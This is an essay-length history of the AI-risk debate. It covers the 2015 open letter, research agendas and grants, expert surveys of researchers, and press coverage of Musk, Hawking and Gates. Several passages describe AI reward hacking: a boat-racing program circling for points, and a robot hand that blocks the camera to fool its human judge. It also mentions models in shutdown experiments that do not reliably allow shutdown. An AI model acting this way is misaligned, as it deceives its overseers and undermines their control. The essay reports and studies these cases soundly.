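The letter is cheerful in tone, and most of it describes recent progress in AI and the benefits that might follow, perhaps even the end of disease and poverty. The signatories recommend more research to make AI "robust and beneficial" while avoiding "potential pitfalls", which they don't name. The most forceful passage is "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The words "extinction", "superintelligence" and "existential risk" don't appear.

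This helps explain how Yann LeCun, head of Facebook's AI laboratory, could sign the same letter as Yudkowsky. LeCun later played down the danger on much the same grounds as Pinker. Etzioni also signed, and later compared the fears of Musk and Hawking, who had signed too, to those of weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. Signing did not require any of them to change his mind, because a researcher who wanted safer driverless cars and thought superintelligence was a fantasy could have agreed with every sentence in the letter.

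The letter is therefore good evidence that many leading researchers thought safety research worthwhile, but it doesn't show how many of them feared a catastrophe. Much of the press missed this distinction, and malachiorion, in *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI*, accused reporters of getting it wrong on purpose.

The signatories took a position on the question Ng would raise a month later. They wrote that "there are concrete research directions that can be pursued today" and attached a list.

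### The research priorities

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, set out that list in full. Their short-term part starts with economics, law and ethics. They wanted forecasts of which jobs machines would take and when, a workable definition of "meaningful human control" over weapons, and a better legal framework for driverless cars. They warned that a carmaker that halved the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on American roads might face 20,000 lawsuits and receive no thanks.

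They divided the computer science under four headings and used the same four again in the long-term part.

| Heading | Question | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Prove that a robot's software meets its specification | Prove that a system stays safe as it rewrites itself |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | Stop a robot vacuum from finding loopholes in its instructions | Teach a very capable system what people value |
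| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | Detect intruders and malicious software | Build a container that the system can't break out of |
| Control | If I built it wrong, can I fix it? | Hand a car back safely to its driver | Build a system that doesn't resist shutdown |

The difference between verification and validity matters because a machine proven to meet its requirements can still behave badly. The proof holds only if the environment meets certain assumptions. A proof that a car will always stop in time may assume a dry road, and is no help on ice. The requirement may also be wrong. The paper gives the example of a robot vacuum told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will dump the dirt on the floor, clean it up, and dump it again. An engineer could prove that it meets the requirement perfectly, even though the owner wanted a clean floor.

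The repeated headings support starting early, because if the vacuum cleaner and a superintelligence can fail in the same way, researchers can study the vacuum cleaner now. This answers Ng better than the asteroid argument does, but it holds for some headings more than others. Engineers had already proved an entire operating-system kernel correct, and the paper cited this as a sign of what might be possible for AI. A kernel has a precise specification, though, and nobody can write one for a language model that is supposed to give helpful answers.

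Some of the long-term problems had no counterpart in everyday systems. For example, a machine that designs its successor would ideally first prove that the successor is trustworthy. But a result related to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems prevents a consistent formal system from proving, in the obvious way, that another system just as powerful is reliable. In 2015 no machine existed on which to test a way around this obstacle.

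Two of the sceptics, Etzioni and Ng, had already contributed to the programme. Russell and colleagues quote a 1994 paper in which Etzioni and Daniel Weld warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe. For teaching machines what people value, Russell and colleagues suggest inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's goals from their behaviour. They cite, among others, a 2000 paper on the method by Ng and Russell. Ng hadn't written it to protect anyone from superintelligence, but he had, in a sense, already worked on a problem he considered premature.

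The three authors rejected the charge that their agenda was "anti-AI". Bostrom, meanwhile, told The New Yorker he feared that researchers' growing interest in privacy, unemployment and driverless cars would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term". He also thought it might connect researchers with different worries.

### Musk's $10 million

Musk committed $10 million to the Future of Life Institute within days of the letter's release. He said he was impressed that leading AI researchers were "saying that AI safety is important". They meant safety in the letter's broad sense, and the grants were just as broad. According to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), nearly 300 applicants competed and 37 teams won a total of about $7 million, an average of roughly $190,000 each.

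In three of the projects, machines would learn what people prefer by observing their behaviour. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon would make AI systems explain their decisions, and Tom Dietterich, the AAAI's president, would study how a system could recognise a situation its designers hadn't foreseen. Other grants went to MIRI for work on superintelligence, to a study of AI's effects on the economy, and to Heather Roff for research on human control of weapons.

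Musk's contribution to this round was limited to $6 million. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Dario Amodei, then an adviser and now the head of Anthropic, helped it review the applications. Open Philanthropy's staff said the main risk was that the research might prove of no use to AI safety. They also regretted that deep learning was under-represented. The organisers had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, possibly because so little money wasn't worth the paperwork.

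Many of the people involved already knew one another. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), an earlier account of the same decision, discloses that one applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy and a friend of several staff, and that MIRI's director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. The grants still brought in people from well outside that circle, such as Veloso and Dietterich. The nearly 300 applications suggest that plenty of researchers could think of work to do, though academics can usually propose something when a grant is available.

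### Five problems for a cleaning robot

In June 2016 Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Two of them, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had been in Puerto Rico. The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended harm from poor design. It illustrates five kinds of problem with a robot that cleans an office.

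The robot may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. This is a negative side effect, like the drained river in the dam example. The owners could penalize the robot for every change it makes beyond its task. If the robot loses two points for the extra time it takes to go around the vase, any penalty above two points will save the vase. But a large penalty may also stop the robot from moving a chair to clean underneath it, and the owners have to decide which changes count.

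Reward hacking means getting the reward without doing the job. If a cleaning robot's owners reward it whenever it sees no mess, it can switch off its camera or cover the mess with a sheet.

Ideally, the owners would spend hours inspecting the robot's work carefully before judging it, but they have time only for a glance. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep a dropped phone, but it can't ask about every object it finds. The paper calls this problem scalable oversight. It becomes harder as machines do more work, especially if people can't judge that work.

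The robot must also learn without doing serious damage, a problem called safe exploration. It can experiment with ways of mopping, but it shouldn't try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Finally, habits that work in an office may be dangerous in a factory. Researchers call this kind of change distributional shift. A robot that can cope with it would at least notice that it was somewhere unfamiliar and become more cautious.

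Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* calls "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" a landmark, although most of its problems were already known. Russell and colleagues had covered several of them, and control engineers had worried about safe exploration for years. The presentation was new. "Concrete Problems" came from people who built machine-learning systems, used the field's own terms and proposed experiments that a graduate student could run that year. It also argued that people could discuss accidents usefully without bringing in superintelligence, which often made the discussion vague. Researchers could now work on safety without having to defend *Superintelligence* to their colleagues.

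An example of reward hacking appeared within six months. OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program steered its boat in circles in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and the boat crashed into others and caught fire. The program scored about 20% more than human players on average without ever finishing the race.

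"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" avoided Ng's objection by choosing problems that existing programs had. But this meant it couldn't show that a remedy for a cleaning robot would work on a machine far more intelligent than its owners.

### What the early work led to

The clearest success came a year later, in June 2017, when Christiano, Amodei, Shane Legg of DeepMind and others described a way to train a program whose goal nobody can write down. A person watches two short clips of the program's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program learns to predict the person's choices, and its predictions become the first program's reward. With about 900 such choices, which took a person less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip without anyone having to define one mathematically.

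Companies later adapted the method to train language models, including ChatGPT. So people who had worried about superintelligence in 2015 produced something useful years before anyone built it, and Ng was wrong to think such work couldn't be productive. In the same experiments, a robot hand placed itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The person judging the clips had rewarded what looked right, as *Concrete Problems* had warned might happen.

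Work that researchers could test on existing programs has done better than work on the mathematics of ideal reasoners. MIRI had concentrated on the mathematics, and in January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication first, because it thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. Ng's doubts were more reasonable about the mathematical work. But MIRI was worried that too little time remained, whereas Ng had objected that it was too early to start.

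The field has grown a great deal. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety that year, and another 500 on policy and other non-technical work. The Future of Life Institute, which volunteers ran in 2015, now has more than 35 full-time staff.

Progress on the problems themselves has been slower. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark listed building machines that don't resist shutdown as a long-term research topic. Ten years later, the models in Palisade's shutdown experiments still didn't reliably allow themselves to be shut down.

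## What AI researchers thought, then and since

Ng and Russell were only two of thousands of AI researchers. Polling of the field began in 1972, when the AI pioneer Donald Michie questioned 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered his question about the risk of machines taking over human affairs called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. At a 2006 conference, 41% of those voting thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would. Müller and Bostrom collected these results and added their own poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

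### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent out their questionnaire in 2012 and 2013, and Bostrom used the answers in *Superintelligence*. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They asked when HLMI would exist and, if it did, how good or bad it would be for humanity in the long run.

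| Group | Replies | Even odds of HLMI (median) | Chance of existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
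| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

The groups roughly agreed about dates but not about danger. The second group, people committed to building general AI, supplied 42% of the replies and heavily influenced the overall figure of 18%. Müller and Bostrom had also organised or hosted the conferences from which the first two groups came. The two groups made up mainly of technical researchers together put the chance of catastrophe at about 7%. The 8% figure is a better guide than the overall figure to what the field's leaders thought, though it comes from only 29 people.

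The catastrophe figures are also means, which a few high answers can raise a lot. If nine people say 2% and one says 90%, the mean is about 11% but the median is 2%. Later surveys usually give the median, so comparing their 5% with this 18% doesn't show that researchers became less worried.

People who think the subject is silly may not reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, told the organisers that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom chose 28 people who hadn't replied and pressed them to do so. Three did, and their dates were generally no later than the other respondents', but three answers are too few to show whether the people who didn't reply were more sceptical.

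### Etzioni's poll and what "more than 25 years" means

Oren Etzioni thought Müller and Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In 2016 he gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence to the 193 fellows of the AAAI, who hold one of the field's main honours, and asked only when we would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

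Etzioni combined the last two groups and wrote that, according to 92.5% of respondents, superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. MIT Technology Review published his article in September as "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that November, in the article that retold the story of Rutherford and Szilard. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. A researcher who expected it in 30 years and was terrified would tick the same box as one who expected it in 1,000 years and gave it no thought. Bostrom had written in his book that the estimates in his own poll gave too little probability to a late arrival.

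The two polls don't conflict. The most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's poll gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2050, and a 50% chance of superintelligence within another 30 years. Anyone who held those views in 2016 would have answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll. His poll is good evidence that hardly any leading researchers expected superintelligence before 2041, and that a sizeable minority never expected it. It can't support his headline, because he didn't ask whether superintelligence was a threat.

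### The 2016 survey

By then Katja Grace, who had written the study of Szilard, already had the answers to a larger survey. In May and June 2016, a few weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, she and four colleagues, including Dafoe, contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of them replied. The funding came from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, all of which were already worried about AI risk.

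"When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?" defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061.

Researchers were more hopeful than afraid. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that HLMI would be extremely good for humanity in the long run, and a 5% chance that it would be extremely bad, with human extinction as the example. Half thought the argument for Good's intelligence explosion was unlikely or quite unlikely to be broadly correct, and the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than people within two years of HLMI.

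The survey also included an extract from Russell's argument about badly chosen goals, followed by questions about it. Two of the questions directly concern the priority claim.

| Does it point to an important problem? | Share | How valuable is work on it today, compared with other problems in AI? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | Much less valuable | 22% |
| Not an important problem | 19% | Less valuable | 41% |
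| Moderately important | 31% | As valuable | 28% |
| Very important | 34% | More valuable | 7% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | Much more valuable | 1.4% |

So 70% thought the problem at least moderately important, but 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other things. Most researchers accepted that the problem was important but doubted that it was urgent, or that they could do anything about it yet. That was close to Ng's position. Only a third thought the problem was harder than other problems in AI.

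*2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), which Grace wrote for AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, describes the same answers as broad support for "the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments". It accurately reports that a third of researchers thought the work at least as valuable as other work, but the case for making AI risk a priority requires that it be more valuable. Only about 8% thought the problem more valuable to work on than others in their own field, which is a weaker claim than saying it deserves more attention than climate change or nuclear war.

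Yet 48% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and only about 12% wanted it lower. The two results are compatible because the second question covered a much wider range of work, including making programs easier to understand and proving that software meets its specification. Respondents were also comparing the effort with its level at the time, which was very low. A researcher could want a tiny field to double and still think that most colleagues should do something else. The survey is therefore decent evidence for the modest request in the 2015 open letter, but poor evidence for Tegmark's larger claim.

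### How much the wording changed the answers

Grace and her colleagues asked some researchers when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, rather than when they could do every task. These researchers put a 50% chance 122 years away, compared with 45 years for the question about tasks.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every job. The date researchers gave for every job should therefore have been no later than the date they gave for every task, but it was 77 years later. Nobody knows why. The people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, and had then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them how much people do at work. The people asked about "every task"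 may also have thought of the kind of task that researchers use to test programs.

A second effect came from whether the question fixed the probability or the date. The researchers asked half the respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance, and the median answer was 40. They asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 40 years, and the median answer was 30%. Together, the two effects could produce very different answers. Among respondents given fixed dates, those asked about HLMI gave it a 10% chance within 20 years, while those asked about all occupations gave 0.01%.

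The published dates average the answers from the two ways of asking about years, but there are separate dates for tasks and occupations. Headlines usually quoted the earlier one. There is no neutral way to ask the question that would show which date researchers really believed, and many of them probably had no settled belief until someone asked.

The forecasts also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Each person gives three points, such as the years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The analysts fit a smooth curve through each person's points and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, stresses that both steps involve judgement. For example, Grace and her colleagues reported a 2016 forecast of a 50% chance that AI could write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2049. A later team, using another way of combining the curves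 that it preferred, gave the 2016 forecast as 2059.

Researchers' forecasts varied more with where they had studied than with how senior they were. Those with a first degree from Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, while those with one from North America gave the same chance within 74 years. Forecasts did not clearly differ by how often a researcher's work was cited.

### Asking again

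Later surveys repeated many of the same questions, which avoids some of these problems. If a strange wording raises the answers by the same amount every time, the change from one year to the next is still informative.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2019 round, which used an easier definition of HLMI. Machines had only to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Even so, the forecast date hardly moved. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which returned to the 2016 definition.

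| Year of survey | Replies | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of automating every job | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 | 5% |
| 2019 | 524 (20%) | 2060 | Not given | 2% |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |

The forecast for HLMI held steady for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in about fourteen months, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Researchers had been watching language models improve since 2018, so the shift suggests that many of them, like the public, changed their minds when they saw ChatGPT.

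Zhang and colleagues also went back to the people who had answered in 2016 and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. Comparing answers from the same people is the best way to find out whether people change their minds. This group's date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but 49 people are too few to rule out chance.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a smaller survey, carried out at three AI conferences in 2018, with 164 complete responses. The median respondent gave even odds that AI could do 90% of the tasks people are paid for within 25 years, and 99% within 50. People who otherwise agree could therefore give dates for "human-level AI" that are decades apart, because they define it by different shares of these tasks.

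Researchers' views on the danger of AI changed less than news coverage after ChatGPT might suggest. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023 because fewer researchers gave very high answers. Researchers did become less hopeful, and their median estimate of the chance of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022.

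Researchers also came to take Russell's problem more seriously. In 2016, 39% called it very important or among the most important in the field, and by 2023 54% did. The share who thought it harder than other problems rose from a third to 57%, and the share who wanted safety research to have a higher priority rose from just under half to 70%. But when Grace and colleagues asked again how valuable it was to work on the problem today, researchers still didn't generally rate it above other work.

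In the same survey, 55% said people's worries about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. Many of these researchers must also have put the chance of extinction at several per cent. They may have thought the public was frightened of the wrong things.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024 but had not released the results by October 2025.

### Who replied, and what they were asked to assume

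Only 15% of the people contacted in 2023 took part, and worried researchers might have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote, argues that this can't explain the median answer of 5%. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Respondents were paid $50, which gave unworried researchers a reason to take part too, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans, the median chance given for human extinction or something similar was still 5%.

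This is a good reply to the charge that activists produced the result, but the answer still comes partly from people who had hardly considered the question. Those who had thought about it a lot were more worried. In 2023, 71% of them gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought about it little. Thinking about the danger may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may think about it more.

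Tom Dietterich, a former AAAI president who had received one of Musk's grants, read the 2023 questions and refused to answer them. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he thought many were written from the point of view of people who already feared extinction. He particularly objected to questions that required respondents to assume HLMI would be built. Not every researcher accepts that assumption, and it meant almost any answer could sound alarming.

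Dietterich was right that the question behind the 5% in the table assumed HLMI would exist. If someone gives HLMI a 60% chance of ever existing and a 5% chance of ending in disaster if it does, the chance of that disaster is 3%. Newspapers that reported a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity left out this condition. But respondents were also asked one of three questions about extinction or permanent loss of power that did not include the assumption, and the medians were 5% or 10%, so the assumption accounts for little of the result.

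His stronger complaint was that most respondents probably hadn't analyzed the risk carefully, and nobody had asked them to. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Grace replied that it was worth having at least one survey of whether researchers were worried.

The answers themselves support Dietterich. In 2023, 47% of those asked gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar disaster by any route. In another group, asked only about disasters caused by people's inability to control AI, 51% gave at least 10%. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the second figure should have been clearly lower, because the second question covered only some of the disasters included in the first.

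Estimates of small probabilities are especially easy to influence. In another study, which Grace and colleagues cite as a caution about their own results, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI almost a million times lower after seeing examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and might be less affected, but nobody has shown that they are. The same team of forecasting researchers found that people with a good record of predicting world events put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%.

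The surveys are thus a weak guide to how large the danger is, but a good guide to what AI researchers thought about it. Most would not rule out a catastrophe, although most were not working to prevent one. In 2014 a newspaper reader could easily have believed that only physicists and billionaires were worried and that people who built AI knew better, but after 2016 that was no longer a reasonable belief.

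### What happened to the forecasts

In 2016 the researchers also predicted when 32 narrower achievements would become feasible, and enough time has passed to check some of the predictions. An achievement counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year, even if it chose not to.

| Achievement | Even odds, from 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 3.6 years (2020) | In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker |
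| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 5.6 years (2022) | In 2022 a leading research robot folded 30 to 40 garments an hour, far too slow |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, from video of the screen | 6 years (2022) | A program reached the top league in 2019, but without meeting the full definition |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 8.8 years (2025) | A program passed the human benchmark on a standard set of 57 games in 2020 |
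| Write a history essay that earns high marks at school | 9.6 years (2026) | GPT-4 got the top grade in an American school history exam with essays in 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 33.8 years (2050) | DeepSeek's model far outscored the best human entrant in 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and think of the theorems | 43.4 years (2059) | AI was solving famous open problems by 2026 |

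StarCraft shows why the definitions matter. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional by five games to none in late 2018, and the next year a later version ranked above 99.8% of active players. Many people counted the forecast as fulfilled three years early. But AlphaStar read data directly from the game, not from video of the screen, and DeepMind never showed that it could beat the very best players half the time. DeepMind then moved on to other projects. It could perhaps have met the definition with another year's work, which would be enough for the task to count as feasible, but nobody can check.

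Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked the survey's list of achievements in March 2023. By his count, the researchers had expected nine by then and ten had happened. He changed his mind about StarCraft two days after publishing. He gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. This score is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). A perfect score is 0, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25.

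A score of 0.21 is therefore only a little better than a forecaster with no opinion would get. The timing was about right, though, since the score got worse when Levermore made every forecast one and a half times as long, and also when he shortened them all. He warned that some of his verdicts were subjective, and he saw no clear reason why people who are good at predicting the next few years should be good at predicting the next fifty.

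A result in mathematics soon supported that warning. The Putnam is an annual contest for North American undergraduates, with twelve problems worth ten points each. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. The researchers had expected AI to take 34 years to reach this level, but it took nine. Those asked how likely it was to happen within ten years had put the chance at 5%.

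The researchers gave publishable mathematics the same 5%. By 2026 AI had solved some well-known open problems, and top journals publish proofs of that kind. The definition also requires the machine to come up with the theorems, and people had posed these problems, often long ago, so on a strict reading the achievement may be incomplete. But most people would have called the proofs the hard part, and the researchers' forecast for those was still off by about thirty years.

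The 2023 respondents had more evidence but made a similar mistake. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. AI solved open problems of this kind three years after the survey.

Experts have continued to underestimate AI progress in shorter-term forecasts. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* predicted that the best AI would solve 33% of the problems in a very hard programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score on one set of problems soon after the survey closed, though later sets may be harder.

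The researchers were far too pessimistic about mathematics and too optimistic about laundry, but this doesn't show that their date for HLMI is wrong by as much. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the last task they master. If robots still can't fold shirts quickly, HLMI hasn't arrived, even if other machines can prove many theorems.

But the danger that Good and Bostrom described depends most on when machines can do AI research, not laundry, and the researchers surveyed in 2016 thought that was a long way off too. Asked when there would be even odds that the job of AI researcher could be automated, the median respondent said in 50 years. Asked for the probability of this within 20 years, the median respondent said 1%. Ten years later people still hold that job, but AI has probably already sped up progress at Anthropic a good deal. Most of the researchers who thought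 Russell's problem could wait were also judging how far away the machines were, and they had less time than they thought for the abilities that matter most to his argument.

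## Who spoke for the danger, and how the press reported it

Few newspaper readers saw the surveys of AI researchers. In 2014 and 2015, they were far more likely to hear about the danger from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking or Bill Gates, none of whom did AI research. Reporters often made the warnings sound stronger or stranger than they were, though Musk and Hawking were partly responsible.

### Musk, Hawking and Gates

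Musk read *Superintelligence* within weeks of its publication. In early August 2014 he recommended it on Twitter, told people to be "super careful with AI" and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The tweet was too short to give reasons, which readers had to find in the book. Bednar (2014) mentioned the tweet less than three months later, when Musk made headlines with a longer answer about AI.

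Musk gave that answer on 24 October at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose aeronautics department was celebrating its centenary. He talked about reusable rockets, Mars and the success of his company SpaceX. About an hour and seven minutes into the recording, according to the Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*, someone in the audience asked whether he planned to go into AI. Silicon Republic quotes him as saying that if he had to guess humanity's biggest existential threat, "it's probably that". Slashdot's *Elon Musk Warns Against Unleashing Artificial Intelligence "Demon"* (2014) reports that he was "increasingly inclined to think" there should be "some regulatory oversight". He then compared AI researchers to the man in stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon.

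By Monday the coverage had dropped most of Musk's hedges. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, wrote that Musk had warned "in no uncertain terms". Salon's *We’re summoning the demon* (2014) changed "some regulatory oversight" to "strict regulations". The headline of International Business Times' *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola* ranked AI above two dangers that Musk hadn't mentioned in his answer. But Musk was partly to blame, because he couldn't expect reporters to lead with "if I had to guess" when he had also talked about summoning a demon.

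Hawking spoke to the BBC that December about a new system Intel had built to help him communicate. It included software that learned how he wrote and suggested his next word. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he said primitive AI of this kind had proved very useful, but full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He thought it "would take off on its own" and redesign itself faster and faster, while slow biological evolution held people back.

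Here Hawking himself made the bolder claim. The article he had signed with Russell that spring said only that an intelligence explosion was possible, and now he said it would happen. The BBC balanced him with Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who was betting that AI would be a force for good. But the two men disagreed less than the BBC's report suggested. Carpenter expected full AI within a few decades, and he admitted that nobody could know whether it would help us, ignore us or destroy us.

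City A.M., a London business newspaper, reported the same interview as a warning about a "robot revolution", although Hawking's quoted remarks don't mention robots. As evidence that robots were getting smarter, it cited a chatbot that had passed a version of the Turing test that June. The chatbot had convinced a third of the judges, in five-minute conversations, that it was a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy.

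During a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 28 January 2015, a user asked Gates how much of an existential threat superintelligence would be. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* quotes his answer in full. Gates said he was "in the camp that is concerned". He expected machines to take over many jobs first without being superintelligent, which "should be positive if we manage it well", and to become intelligent enough to worry about a few decades later. He agreed with Musk and didn't understand "why some people are not concerned".

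Latin Post's *Microsoft Founder Bill Gates Calls Artificial Intelligence One of Our Biggest Threats* (2015) left out the sentence about a positive outcome and added one about being "very careful", which Musk had said at MIT. The headline of Silicon UK's *Bill Gates* makes Gates seem to admit to being a bit nervous, in words he never wrote. TechRadar's *Scared of robots* acknowledged that Gates was more measured than Hawking, but in the text rather than the headline.

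Gates was hopeful about AI for much of the session. Design News (2015) quotes his prediction that within ten years computers would be very good at vision, speech and translation, and that robots would be able to pick fruit and move hospital patients. He was right about the computers but too optimistic about the robots, as were the researchers who expected a machine to fold laundry by 2022. *Bill Gates on Reddit* (Hutt, 2016) reports that he repeated his view of the danger the following year. Microsoft's research chief, Eric Horvitz, disagreed, telling the BBC in the same week as Gates's first session that he didn't think people would lose control of AI.

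### Two popular retellings

Readers could get the argument itself from Tim Urban, who wrote long, funny essays illustrated with stick figures on his blog, Wait But Why. He published "The AI Revolution" in two parts in January 2015, and Musk recommended it on Twitter. Urban's version of the paperclip machine is Turry, a robot arm that a small company builds to write friendly notes in realistic handwriting. Turry's goal is to write as many notes as possible and keep improving. Her makers connect her to the internet for an hour because she says it will help her learn. A month later everyone on Earth is dead, and Turry is turning the planet into notes.

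The essay is more faithful to Bostrom than most news reports were. Urban explains that Turry doesn't hate anybody, and he mentions sceptics who thought enthusiasts badly underestimated how hard AI would be. But he took his dates, 2040 for human-level AI and around 2060 for superintelligence, from Müller and Bostrom's poll and presented them as what experts thought, although people committed to building general AI had strongly influenced the result.

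Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and author, gave a 14-minute TED talk in June 2016 called "Can we build AI without losing control over it?". He asked his audience to accept that intelligence is information processing, that people will go on improving their machines, and that human beings are nowhere near the highest possible intelligence. If all three are true, he argued, we will eventually build machines far cleverer than ourselves unless a catastrophe stops us. This is a good argument that such machines will be built eventually, but it doesn't show how soon.

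Harris also argued that electronic circuits work about a million times faster than the brain's, so a machine no cleverer than a team of good researchers could do 20,000 years of their work in a week. The arithmetic is right, since a million weeks is about 19,000 years. But Harris assumed that a machine's thinking speeds up as much as its circuits do, and that research never has to wait for an experiment. Today's language models write perhaps a hundred times faster than a person types, far short of a million times.

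His best observation was that people find this kind of disaster fun to think about, though they would never think of a famine that way, and that this was part of the problem.

### Fame and expertise

The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* compared Musk to Tony Stark, the inventor who becomes Iron Man, and said that when a pioneer like him worries about AI, "the world listens". Nobody's expertise covered the whole argument, so whether the world should have listened depends on which part was at issue. Hawking knew better than almost anyone whether physics allows a machine to outthink a brain, but he had no special knowledge of how machines acquire goals. Musk had seen some of the research because he invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. AI researchers understood existing programs best, but they were poor forecasters, and few had studied what would follow if machines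 overtook people.

The endorsements weren't independent. Musk was recommending Bostrom's book, Gates said he agreed with Musk, and Hawking had written with Russell. Their support shows that some very clever people found one argument convincing, which is a reason to read the argument but is only slight evidence that it is right.

Some AI academics took a calmer view. In *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses*, a guide for university teachers, Burton, Koenig and colleagues (2017) treat the warnings as a response to Bostrom's book and call Gates "a little more circumspect" than Musk. They consider runaway AI probably unlikely compared with lost jobs or killer robots, but they consider the stakes extremely high.

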